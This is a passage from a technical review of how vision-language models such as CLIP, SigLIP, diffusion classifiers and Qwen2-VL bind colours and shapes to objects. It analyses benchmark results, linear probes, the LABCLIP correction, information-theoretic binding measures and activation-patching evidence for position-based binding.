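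- In the relational set, "cylinder left of cube" competes with "cube left of cylinder", "cylinder right of cube" and two labels that mention an absent sphere.

They also tested whether a model could bind a colour to a shape if it had never seen the two together in training. This is a harder test than choosing between two captions, which a model might pass by learning each pair in its training data separately. They used 14 of the 24 combinations of colour and shape for training and two for validation, and held out the other eight, which are the cubes and cylinders that appear only in condition B of CoGenT. They held out arrangements in the relational set in the same way.

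The table shows the accuracy of the original CLIP and of a version that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned on the training combinations. For the original CLIP, the three columns are just three different test sets.

| Task and model | Training combinations | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, CLIP | 94.2 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| One object, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 89.1 | 78.5 |
| Two objects, CLIP | 27.0 | 7.2 | 31.4 |
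| Two objects, fine-tuned | 86.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Relation, CLIP | 26.8 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation, fine-tuned | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CLIP names single objects very well, but with two objects its scores are roughly what a bag-of-words model would get. Such a model would rule out the random labels, since each mentions something that isn't in the scene, and guess among the other three, which gives 33%. CLIP scores 31.4% on the held-out scenes. When it was wrong, its answer still had either the right colour or the right shape in 98.5% of cases. In the relational task, a bag-of-words model would give "cylinder left of cube" and "cube left of cylinder" the same score. It would have to guess both the word, "left" or "right", and the order of the objects, which gives 25%. CLIP scores 26.8% on the training arrangements.

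The scores of 7.2% and 0.0% are less informative, although they look far worse. The two-object validation set contains only one kind of scene, a brown cube with a green cylinder, and the held-out relational set has only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube. If CLIP scores one false label slightly above the correct one in such scenes, it will be wrong almost every time. BLIP's results on the held-out relational set support this reading, since the smaller model scores 0.0% and the larger one 40.3%.

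The fine-tuned model's drop from 86.9% to 0.3% has a similar cause. Every held-out scene pairs a cube and a cylinder in colours that those shapes never had in training. The false labels swap those colours, and six of the eight possible swaps were correct answers during fine-tuning. A model that has learned which labels tend to be right will choose one of those and miss the true label nearly every time. The result shows that fine-tuning failed to teach binding as a general skill, but it isn't evidence of something worse than a bag of words.

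Lewis and colleagues also tried to fix the problem on the text side by replacing CLIP's text encoder with explicit rules for combining words. They trained these rules to match CLIP's image vectors, which they left unchanged. One rule represents each adjective as a matrix A and each noun as a vector n. The phrase is the product A·n, so "red" can act differently on different shapes. In the two-object task, this rule reached 99.4% on the training combinations and 0.1% on the held-out ones. Multiplying the two word vectors entry by entry gave 86.7% and 0.1%, and adding them gave 32.5% and 21.4%.

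The products therefore failed here, even though they can express binding in principle. Lewis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's representation of the visual world is poorly suited to composition. That conclusion may be too strong, because linear probes can recover the pairing of colour and shape from CLIP's image vectors with high accuracy. The products may also have failed because 14 combinations are too few to learn a general rule from.

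Experiments by Uselis and colleagues point to the second reason. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch with a contrastive objective, then tested them on scenes containing only objects absent from training. The false answers swapped attributes between the two objects in the scene. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training to bind the rest reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000 objects, the largest case, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. A product of concepts most accurately predicted the vectors of the models that did best on unseen objects.

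Most of these models take lists of symbols as input instead of images. They show that a model can bind attributes to objects even though it compresses each scene into one vector, but they don't show that training on photographs and web captions would produce this ability.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Image generators offer a useful comparison, because they have to put the right colour on the right object. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared CLIP with two of them, Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion. Both are diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise under the guidance of a text. Clark and Jaini turned them into classifiers as follows:

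1. Add a random amount of noise to the image x.
2. Have the model remove the noise twice, once with each caption as its guide, which produces two reconstructions.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² of each reconstruction x̂.
4. Repeat this with other noise, average the errors with more weight on the less noisy versions, and choose the caption with the smaller average.

If the image shows a yellow sphere, the caption "a yellow sphere" should help the model restore the image more than "a gray sphere" does. Using the same noise for both captions ensures that any difference in error comes from the text.

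The test images were again CLEVR-like, with two objects of different shapes, and each task had 1,000 examples with two captions to choose from. In the control tasks, one caption named something absent from the image. In the binding tasks, both captions mentioned only things that were present:

| What the model has to decide | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is present (control) | 85 | 91 | 91 |
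| Which colour is present (control) | 96 | 85 | 94 |
| Which shape has which colour, both objects in the caption | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Which shape has which size, both objects in the caption | 99 | 63 | 52 |
| Which colour has which size, both objects in the caption | 86 | 59 | 48 |
| The colour of one object, given its shape | 73 | 59 | 53 |
| The shape of one object, given its colour | 66 | 65 | 52 |

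CLIP identifies shapes and colours correctly more than 90% of the time but performs at chance in every binding task. This result is more convincing than the PUG result because the control tasks rule out poor recognition as the cause.

The diffusion models can bind attributes to objects, though not reliably. Imagen did much better when the captions described both objects. When they described only one, it often chose the caption with the larger object's colour, even if that caption gave the colour to the wrong shape. Clark and Jaini suspect that when the image is very noisy, the colour of a large area is more useful to the model than which object has that colour. With both objects in the caption, Imagen also scored 69 to 74% on linking shapes, colours or sizes to left and right, while Stable Diffusion and CLIP stayed near 50%.

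Clark and Jaini attribute the advantage over CLIP partly to cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on individual words of the text during processing. CLIP encodes the text and image separately and compares only the two final vectors. They also credit Imagen's text encoder, the language model T5. Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, does worse but still matches colours to shapes 85% of the time, so that encoder's output must contain more than a list of words.

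The comparison can't establish that cross-attention is the cause. The three models differ in size, training data and image resolution, as Clark and Jaini acknowledge, and they also had different training objectives. A diffusion model has a larger training error on an image if it gives the cube the sphere's colour. CLIP's training rarely penalises this kind of mistake, because it contrasts the true caption with captions of other images, and hardly any of those describe the same objects with their colours exchanged.

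*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) calculates how little a model's training loss rises when it binds attributes to the wrong objects. Let π be the probability that a false caption in training is a swapped version of the true one, and M the margin by which the model scores the true caption above the swapped one. Reversing all the pairings of a model that binds correctly raises its loss by π times the average of M, plus or minus small error terms. If one false caption in 10,000 is a swap and the average margin is 5, the loss rises by about 0.0005. The best possible model still binds correctly, but learning to bind lowers the loss very little. The result holds for any way of scoring images against captions, including one with cross-attention. If this small difference in loss is the main reason for CLIP's failure, adding cross-attention without changing the objective or the data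 would not be enough.

### SigLIP 2 and other newer contrastive models

The models discussed so far all date from 2021 to 2023. The best-known successors to CLIP are SigLIP and SigLIP 2, both from Google. CLIP's training ranks the captions in a batch against one another, whereas SigLIP's scores each image-caption pair separately. SigLIP 2 is multilingual and, according to *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, also learns from images without captions. The tests below use photographs or generated pictures, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those on CLEVR and PUG.

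SigLIP appears to bind colours better than CLIP. *Auto-Comp* (2026), which tests models on captions with swapped colours, found that models with SigLIP's objective consistently beat those with CLIP's. The best ones had also all trained on WebLI, Google's large collection of web images, so the data may matter as much as the objective. With two objects, swapped colours still account for about half of SigLIP's errors. Realistic surroundings made colour binding worse in almost every case, by as much as 10.5 points on the hardest task.

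*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares SigLIP with the smallest standard CLIP model on ARO and SugarCrepe. SigLIP is ahead by 5 to 14 points on attributes and objects. It is barely ahead when the false caption replaces a relation, and 1.2 points behind when the false caption swaps two objects.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion about colour. In its test, the false caption changes one colour word to another. CLIP scored the true caption higher 82.7% of the time and SigLIP only 47.7%, with SigLIP 2 in between. But replacing a colour word tests whether a model recognises a colour, not whether it binds that colour to the right object. SigLIP was also at chance when the false caption named a different object, which is hard to reconcile with how well it classifies images, so the result may reflect the test's set-up.

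The clearest measure of progress on colours is ColorSwap, where two images and two captions differ only in which object has which colour. *CompoSET* (2026) gives these results, scored in the same way as Winoground, with chance at 16.7%:

| Model | ColorSwap group score |
|---|---|
| CLIP L/14, OpenAI | 6.0 |
| CLIP B/32 | 8.7 |
| CLIP B/16, trained on two billion image-text pairs | 19.3 |
| MetaCLIP-2 H/14, a newer and larger model | between 16.5 and 25.6 |

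The 16.7% is based on four independent random scores. A bag-of-words model would have a group score of zero, because it ranks the two captions the same way for both images and so gets one image wrong in every item. Compared with that baseline, the improvement from 6% to around 20% suggests that the newer models have some ability to bind colours, although they still fail on about four items in five.

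SigLIP 2 has similar trouble when a caption combines several facts. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests objects and their relations at increasing levels of complexity, first together and then one part at a time. At level 3, SigLIP 2 scores 18.9% on the combined test and 33.7% on the separate parts. At level 6, the scores fall to 5.9% and 14.7%. OpenCLIP does better than SigLIP 2 at every level, scoring 28.8% on the combined test at level 3 and 10.1% at level 6, so a newer contrastive model isn't necessarily better at putting the parts of a scene together.

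## Whether CLIP's embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP's near-chance scores on swapped captions have two possible explanations. Its embeddings (the single vectors into which it condenses an image or a caption) may record only which colours and shapes are present, not which colour goes with which shape. Or the image and caption embeddings may both record the pairing but encode it differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether the pairings match. Fixing the first problem would require retraining the encoders, while a small correction to one of the vectors might be enough to fix the second.

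A simple model shows how the second explanation could work. Let s be the sum of the concepts red, blue, cube and sphere. The image vector is u = s + βb, where β is +1 for a red cube with a blue sphere and −1 for a blue cube with a red sphere. The text vector is v = s + γc, where γ is +1 or −1 in the same way. If b and c have length one and are at right angles to each other and to s, then

u·v = s·s + βγ(b·c) = s·s.

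The match score is the same for the true caption and the swapped one, even though each vector contains the pairing.

### What linear probes recover

To decide between the two explanations, Koishigarina and colleagues tested each encoder without the other. For every kind of object, they trained one linear probe on CLIP's image vectors and another on its text vectors to name that object's colour in two-object scenes, and tested both on held-out pairs of coloured objects. These are the test accuracies for the largest CLIP model in the study, next to its accuracy in choosing between the true and the swapped caption:

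| Images | Caption choice | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Two smaller CLIP models score between 0.90 and 0.98 on the images. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the image and text vectors both contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that CLIP fails only when it compares the two vectors.

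They compare these results with random guessing among all the colours, which is right 12% of the time when there are eight. This baseline is too low, because a probe that detects only which two colours are present will be right half the time on PUG:SPARE and about 56% of the time on CLEVR, where the two objects sometimes share a colour.

If a probe finds the correct pairing in a share p of the scenes and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)g. An accuracy of 0.96 on CLEVR then gives a p of about 91%, and 0.95 on PUG:SPARE gives 90%. For the weakest model on CLEVR, with an accuracy of 0.90, p is 77%, so the conclusion still holds under the stricter baseline.

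The probes' simplicity also strengthens the result. Suppose the image vector recorded which side the cube is on and which side the red object is on, but nothing that connected the two. The cube is red only when the two sides match, and no weighted sum of the two signals can pick out those cases, so a linear probe couldn't recover the cube's colour from position. For a linear probe to succeed on PUG:SPARE, where either animal can have any colour on either side, the vector itself must already combine colour and animal in some form.

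### Encoders trained to be bags of words

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders meant to be bags of words. They gave CLIP's two encoders new random weights and trained them to predict what share of the objects has each colour. For a red cube and a blue sphere, the correct answer is half red and half blue, and it would be the same if the colours were swapped. Linear probes trained on the resulting vectors for CLEVR reached 0.66 on images and 0.85 on text.

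Both scores are lower than CLIP's, which suggests that a long vector alone doesn't make the pairing readable. But both are above 0.56, the highest score expected from a true bag of words. By the formula above, a score of 0.66 corresponds to finding the pairing in 22% of scenes, and 0.85 to finding it in 66%.

Chance might explain the image score. Each shape appears in 128 of the 192 combinations, and only about 13 of those are in its test set. A bag-of-words vector would lead to the same answer for every image of a combination, so a few lucky combinations could raise the average considerably. The text score is too high to be explained by chance. A more likely explanation is that training rewarded the encoders for predicting colours but didn't penalise them for keeping other information. All the captions have the form "red cube and blue sphere", so an encoder that retained some of the word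 order would also retain some information about which colour goes with which shape.

The perfect score on CLIP's text vectors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since an encoder with no training in binding also scores fairly high. The image result is more convincing because the gap, between 0.66 and 0.96, is much larger. But some of that gap may reflect better vision, because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of photographs and the control encoder from only a few thousand CLEVR scenes.

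### Adding more objects

Koishigarina and colleagues repeated the probing on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects. Accuracy on text stayed above 0.8, while accuracy on images fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. They suggest that objects in a picture are harder to separate because they overlap, while words remain separate tokens.

The scoring rule accounts for part of the fall in accuracy. A scene with ten objects has more than three cubes on average, and the probe's answer counts as correct only if it gives every cube's colour. If the probe were right about each cube 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three or four cubes right only about 60% of the time. The information about each object may therefore decline much more slowly than the probe's accuracy does.

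Koishigarina and colleagues tested even more crowded scenes with a search task that Campbell and colleagues had given to generative VLMs. Each image is full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contain one red sphere. For each number of objects, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 800 image vectors to detect the red sphere, and tested it on 100. Accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, both on CLEVR scenes and on images of coloured letters. CLIP itself performed at chance when choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't. A classifier trained on vectors from a CLIP model with random weights also performed at chance.

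They argue that a bag of words couldn't detect the red sphere, because the image already contains red things and spheres. That is true if the bag of words only lists which concepts are present, but not if it counts them. Without the red sphere, there are as many red objects as cubes, since all the cubes are red and nothing else is. With it, there is one more red object than there are cubes. If a vector counted colours and shapes separately, a linear classifier could detect the red sphere by subtracting the number of cubes from the number of red objects, without any information about which colour belongs to which shape. Counting to within one among 35 objects is difficult, but the classifier only has to be right 80% of the time.

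A better test would keep the number of objects of each colour and each shape the same, for example by replacing a red cube and a green sphere with a red sphere and a green cube. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) included a control of this kind, though with flat shapes on a white background. Each image has a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is red, yellow or purple, and is either a circle or an upright triangle. No other object combines one of these colours with one of these shapes. A probe has to predict the target's colour and shape from the six possible combinations.

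The researchers then made a second version of the image by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's, so the total number of each colour and shape stayed the same. They counted a pair of images as correct only if the probe was right about both. Random guessing gets both right 1/36 of the time, or 2.8%. On CLIP's summary vector, linear probes scored 5.7% and small neural networks scored 8.7%, although both kinds of probe were right at least 96% of the time when the target appeared alone.

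Counting seems to explain much of what these probes did. On single images, a probe on SigLIP's summary vector was right 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the clutter, compared with 17% for guessing. On the pairs, it was right only 3.2% of the time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also found that decoys affected a probe on the average of SigLIP's patch tokens, which would not have happened if the probe had located the target itself. It scored 28.4 points higher with three decoys of the target's shape than with one, and lower with more decoys of the other target shape.

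Despite the pair scores, the summary vector may still record which attribute belongs to which object. A probe that relies on totals gives the same answer for both images in a pair, so it can never get both right, even if the vector contains other information it could have used. Training the probe on exchanged pairs would be a fairer test. But the result shows that high accuracy in a crowded scene, as in the search task, isn't enough to establish binding.

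The same study found the pairing in CLIP's patch tokens. The probe learns a query vector q, gives each patch token xᵢ a weight αᵢ that grows with q·xᵢ, and classifies the weighted average Σαᵢxᵢ. It can therefore give more weight to the patches that contain the target. It got 99% of the pairs right. In a plain average over N tokens, changing only M of them moves the average by about M/N of the change in those tokens. If the target covers nine of SigLIP's 729 patches, that is little more than 1%, and every other object in the image also shifts the average.

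### LABCLIP, a correction with one matrix

If the image and text vectors encode the pairing differently, it should be possible to translate one encoding into the other. Koishigarina and colleagues do this with a single matrix A. Their method, LABCLIP, replaces the score u·v with u·(Av) and leaves both encoders unchanged.

In the simple model from the beginning of this section, a suitable matrix is A = I + kbcᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a positive number. Multiplying the text vector by A gives

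Av = s + γc + kγb,

and the score becomes

u·(Av) = s·s + kβγ.

The last term is +k if the image and caption have the same pairing and −k if they don't, so the true caption now scores highest.

In reality, nobody knows the directions b and c in advance, so LABCLIP learns the matrix from examples:

1. Compute the image and text vectors once with the frozen encoders, and start with A equal to the identity matrix, which reproduces CLIP's original scores.
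2. Take a batch of B images with their captions, and add a swapped version of each caption.
3. Score every image against all 2B captions.
4. Adjust A to raise the scores of the true pairs relative to the others, using CLIP's own contrastive loss.

For the largest model, the matrix A has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, while fine-tuning the whole model means adjusting 428 million parameters. Since u·(Av) = (Aᵀu)·v, one can in principle transform either the text vector or the image vector. Transforming the text is more practical because people can keep using the CLIP image vectors they have already stored.

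These results are for test scenes. In the harder version of the task, the model must pick the right caption from all those in the dataset.

| Task | CLIP | LABCLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, true or swapped caption | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CLEVR, all captions | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE, true or swapped caption | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE, all captions | 0.06 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

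This is the strongest evidence for the second explanation. The matrix can't add information about the image, because it leaves the image vector unchanged. The score is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, so LABCLIP can use only information that a linear probe could also extract.

Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes. After the correction, their cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. The low initial values fit the idea of two different encodings. The rise is less informative, because the training was meant to align the text vectors with the image vectors.

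### What the matrix learns

LABCLIP doesn't learn a general rule for combining colours and shapes. It got only 1.29% right on Lewis and colleagues' two-object test, which uses combinations absent from training. The model that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned did about as badly. When Koishigarina and colleagues rearranged the same data so that every coloured shape appeared somewhere in training, LABCLIP got 94.3%.

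CLEVR has only 24 kinds of coloured object and PUG:SPARE has 96, both far fewer than the 768 dimensions of the vectors. The matrix may therefore learn a separate translation for each kind, matching "red cube" in the text to whatever signals a red cube in the image. The results show that CLIP's vectors contain which colour belongs to which object for objects like these, but not that they encode it in a systematic way that extends to new ones.

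Koishigarina and colleagues also object to the labels in that test, which describe only one of the two objects. They argue that for an image of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the false label "yellow cube" could reasonably match better than "yellow sphere", because it mentions something about both objects. Their own captions describe the whole scene. This criticism is fair when the test is used to measure binding in the original CLIP, but it doesn't explain why LABCLIP's score depends so heavily on which combinations are in the training data.

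For photographs, they trained LABCLIP on a smaller CLIP model, using either COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people, or CC3M, three million captioned images from the web. They made the false captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives. NegCLIP, whose fine-tuning changed all of CLIP's weights, serves as a comparison:

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP (COCO) | LABCLIP (CC3M) | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
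| ARO, attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ARO, relations | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SugarCrepe, "add" | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SugarCrepe, "replace" | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| SugarCrepe, "swap" | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, naming one object | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, naming one object | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

A single matrix thus achieves most of NegCLIP's improvement on ARO, but it also makes CLIP somewhat worse at ordinary classification. Accuracy falls slightly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by five to ten points on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Only the matching of images with text gets worse. The image vectors haven't changed, so a classifier trained directly on them does as well as before.

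The gains on photographs are weaker evidence of binding than the gains on rendered scenes. If ū is the average image vector, the score of a caption is

u·(Av) = ū·(Av) + (u − ū)·(Av).

The first term depends only on the caption, so the matrix can learn to score odd-sounding captions lower for every image. Shuffling words produces many such captions, such as "a dirt with a small road", and ARO's false captions are often just as strange. Without shuffled captions in training, LABCLIP scores 0.64 on ARO's attributes and 0.59 on its relations, no better overall than CLIP. On CLEVR, a swapped caption such as "blue cube and red sphere" sounds as normal as the true one, and LABCLIP scores 0.95 even without swapped captions in training. CLEVR has so few possible captions that ordinary batches probably contain enough similar ones for LABCLIP to learn the difference.

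### Measuring binding in bits

The accuracy of a probe depends on the number of objects, the colours and the way the researchers score the answers, which makes it hard to compare experiments. Huang and colleagues propose a measure based on information theory. Recall that the feature code F lists which features a scene contains, and the object code O lists which objects. For a model's representation Z, they define binding information as

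I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects without the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, both in bits. Dividing their difference by H(O) gives the share of the uncertainty that the representation removes.

If a scene is equally likely to show a red cube with a blue sphere or a blue cube with a red sphere, there is one bit of uncertainty about which it shows. The share of this uncertainty that a representation removes ranges from 0% for a bag of words to 100% for a perfect representation. If the best possible probe is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the representation contains only 0.53 bits of information about which scene it is. A share of 53% may therefore correspond to 90% accuracy.

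Some of the information about objects is just information about features. A representation that reveals the absence of anything red also rules out red cubes. To exclude this, Huang and colleagues define a second quantity, the binding information beyond the features. The object code determines the feature code, so this is a simple difference:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) directly, but a probe can estimate it. The probe assigns a probability to every possible object code. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct code) equals H(O | Z) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting the loss from H(O) therefore gives a lower bound on the binding information, apart from sampling error, and better probes bring this bound closer to the true value. The estimate for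 binding beyond the features is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it also depends on the loss of a second probe, which predicts the features. If that second probe is poor, the estimate may be too high.

The 64 possible objects produce too many object codes to learn each one separately, so Huang and colleagues train one probe per object. Each probe predicts whether its object is present, given the representation and the correct answers for all earlier objects on the list. They then add up the probes' losses.

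Their main experiment uses flat shapes. Each image contains 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, out of eight of each. The model is DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder from Meta that learned from images without captions. They compared its summary token, which represents the whole image, with the full set of patch tokens:

| Representation and probe | Binding information recovered | Beyond the features |
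|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, neural network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens, attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average of the patch tokens, much like the probe of Michalkiewicz and colleagues, and almost always puts its largest weight on the object in question. The patch tokens therefore contain nearly all the attribute-object pairings in a scene with 18 objects, while the best probe recovers fewer than half of them from the summary token.

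A quadratic probe uses products of the vector's entries as well as the entries themselves. Huang and colleagues argue that linear probes are insufficient for measuring binding, because features can combine in so many ways that separating the combinations linearly may require exponentially many dimensions. The gap between 0.8% and 37.9% supports them if the aim is to find out what information the vector contains. But CLIP's match score, with or without LABCLIP's matrix, is linear in the image vector, so information that only a quadratic probe can recover doesn't help CLIP choose a caption. If CLIP's vectors resembled DINOv2's in such crowded scenes, no single matrix could correct the matching.

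Huang and colleagues also measured CLIP, although not with the same inputs. They joined its summary token to the average of its patch tokens, which is more than CLIP uses for matching. For binding beyond the features, the shares were:

| Model | Flat shapes | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% |

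CLIP does better than DINOv2 on both sets, so training on captions doesn't seem to have made its image representation unusually poor at binding. The 68% on CLEVR doesn't contradict the linear probes' 0.96, because one is measured in bits and the other is an accuracy, and the scenes differ.

Some of the information is missing because objects hide one another. In another CLEVR experiment, Huang and colleagues raised the camera step by step to reduce this, and the share for DINOv2 rose from 45.0% at the lowest position to 58.7% at the highest.

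### Which patches belong to the same object

Patch tokens could support binding if a model represents which patches belong to the same object. A colour in one patch and a corner in another could then be traced to the same cube. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* with a probe that takes two patch tokens and predicts whether they come from the same object. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined every object, rather than rendered scenes.

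Their best probe computes the score xᵀWy + b, where x and y are the two tokens, W is a learned matrix and b is a learned number. This multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other, which a linear probe can't do. Suppose one number in each token is +1 for patches of the cube and −1 for patches of the sphere. The product of the two numbers is +1 when the patches belong to the same object and −1 when they don't. Their sum is +2 for two cube patches, −2 for two sphere patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold on the sum separates matching pairs from mixed ones.

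Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large and 82.9% on CLIP, making 64% and 38% fewer errors than that baseline. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images. Li and colleagues conclude that the ability to tell whether two patches come from the same object depends on certain kinds of training and not on the architecture alone.

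Li and colleagues also tested whether the grouping information affects DINOv2's performance. They shuffled the part of each token that the probe uses among the patches of an image. A newly trained component for outlining individual objects scored 28.2% after the shuffling, compared with 35.1% without it. The comparison assumes that the probe cleanly separates grouping information from feature information, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

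High accuracy on this test may partly reflect distance, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output changes with the distance d between two patches of one object. The probability that it assigns to "same object" roughly follows

P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

For CLIP on COCO photographs, λ is about 7.6 patches and c is about 0.42. The part of the signal that depends on distance thus falls to 37% of its initial strength over 7.6 patches. The signal that remains at long range seems to depend on the kind of object the patches show. In DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the probe was 12 to 14 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance made little difference.

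The same tendency appears in a test image from Li and colleagues, which contains two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe groups patches by individual object, but in later layers it increasingly treats all the cars as one object. This could make it harder for a model to count several identical blue spheres, because it needs to keep them apart to count them. Researchers could test this directly by rendering two identical spheres at a series of distances and then changing the colour of one.

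## How generative models link features to objects through position

Patch tokens record which colour belongs to which shape, even in crowded scenes. A generative VLM passes all of these tokens to a language model, so the pairing should be available when the model writes its answer. But to describe the sphere in a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the language model has to take the colour from the sphere's patches rather than the cube's. Experiments on several open models suggest that it first computes the object's position, then retrieves the features at that position.

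### Binding IDs, from text to images

The idea comes from research on models that only process text. After reading "box A contains an apple and box B contains a banana", a language model can name the contents of box B. Feng and Steinhardt found that it relies on binding IDs, which are vectors that mark words as belonging together, whatever the words mean. In simplified form, the model adds the same ID to both members of a pair:

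- box A is u_A + b₁ and the apple is u_apple + b₁
- box B is u_B + b₂ and the banana is u_banana + b₂

To find the contents of box B, the model retrieves the item with the ID b₂. If an experimenter swaps the IDs of the two fruits, the model should answer "apple", and such swaps do cause this kind of error. The IDs also work for combinations that did not appear in training, unlike a code with one vector for every possible pair.

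Images are harder, because each object covers several patch tokens and the model has to connect them to words in the prompt. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) tests this connection with 3D objects rendered in Blender. Suppose the image shows a red cone and a blue cube, and the text assigns one item to the red object and another to the blue one. To name the cone's item, a model has to get the cone's colour from the image and then find the item for that colour in the text. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that the model gives the same binding ID to an object's image tokens and to the words that refer to it.

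*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* used the same task with a model from the LLaVA-OneVision family, which answered 99.5% of the English questions correctly. The researchers swapped the two objects' activations one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct item fell. The drop was largest around layer 15. Both studies show that the link exists for rendered objects, but neither shows what the shared ID consists of.

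### Position before features

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, argue that the ID is the object's place in the image, and call it a position ID. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM whose language model has 28 layers. Their images show flat coloured shapes on a grid, not rendered scenes, and each shape covers a square of four patches. The model has to complete a caption that describes every object except one. For an image of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the caption might be "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", and the correct completion is "green triangle".

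Using six objects in two columns, Assouel and colleagues plotted the activations of the last token, just before the model names the missing object, along the two directions in which they vary most. In layers 19 and 20, the points cluster by the missing object's position, whatever its colour and shape. In layers 23 to 27, they cluster by its colour and shape instead.

Another analysis uses all the dimensions. For every pair of images, the researchers computed how similar the last token's activations are, then compared this with two predictions. If the activations encode only position, the similarity should be

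S_position = 1 − d/d_max,

where d is the distance between the places of the two missing objects and d_max is the largest such distance. If they encode only features, it should be

S_features = ½(same colour) + ½(same shape),

where each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a red square and a blue circle that are missing from the same place in their respective images, S_position is 1 and S_features is 0. The observed similarities match the position prediction best in layer 19 and the feature prediction best in later layers.

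### Two ways of patching the same heads

The order of the layers suggests that the model uses the position to find the features, but it could also compute the two separately. To test this, Assouel and colleagues patched attention heads, the components that let one token collect information from others, several of which are in each layer of the language model. They replaced the output of one head at a time, only at the last token.

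Suppose the original image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions the red square. The right continuation is "blue". The replacement activations come from a second image with the same caption:

| | Test for position heads | Test for feature heads |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the second image | blue circle | red square |
| Right in the second image | red square | green triangle |
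| Missing from the caption | blue circle, on the left | green triangle, on the right |
| Expected answer after patching a position head | "red" | "blue", no change |
| Expected answer after patching a feature head | "blue", no change | "green" |

In the test for position heads, the missing object has the same features in both images but a different position. A head that transmits "left" directs the model to the red square in the original image, while a head that transmits "blue circle" changes nothing. The test for feature heads keeps the object's position the same and changes its features, so only heads that transmit features affect the answer.

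The researchers measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. If g is the logit of the expected new answer minus the logit of the original answer, the effect of a head is

s = g(after patching) − g(before patching).

If "blue" leads "red" by 5 before patching and by 1 after, s is (−1) − (−5) = 4, so the head clearly matters even though the model still answers "blue". When scores were averaged over 50 samples per test, the position heads were mainly in layers 18 to 21 and the feature heads in layers 21 to 27.

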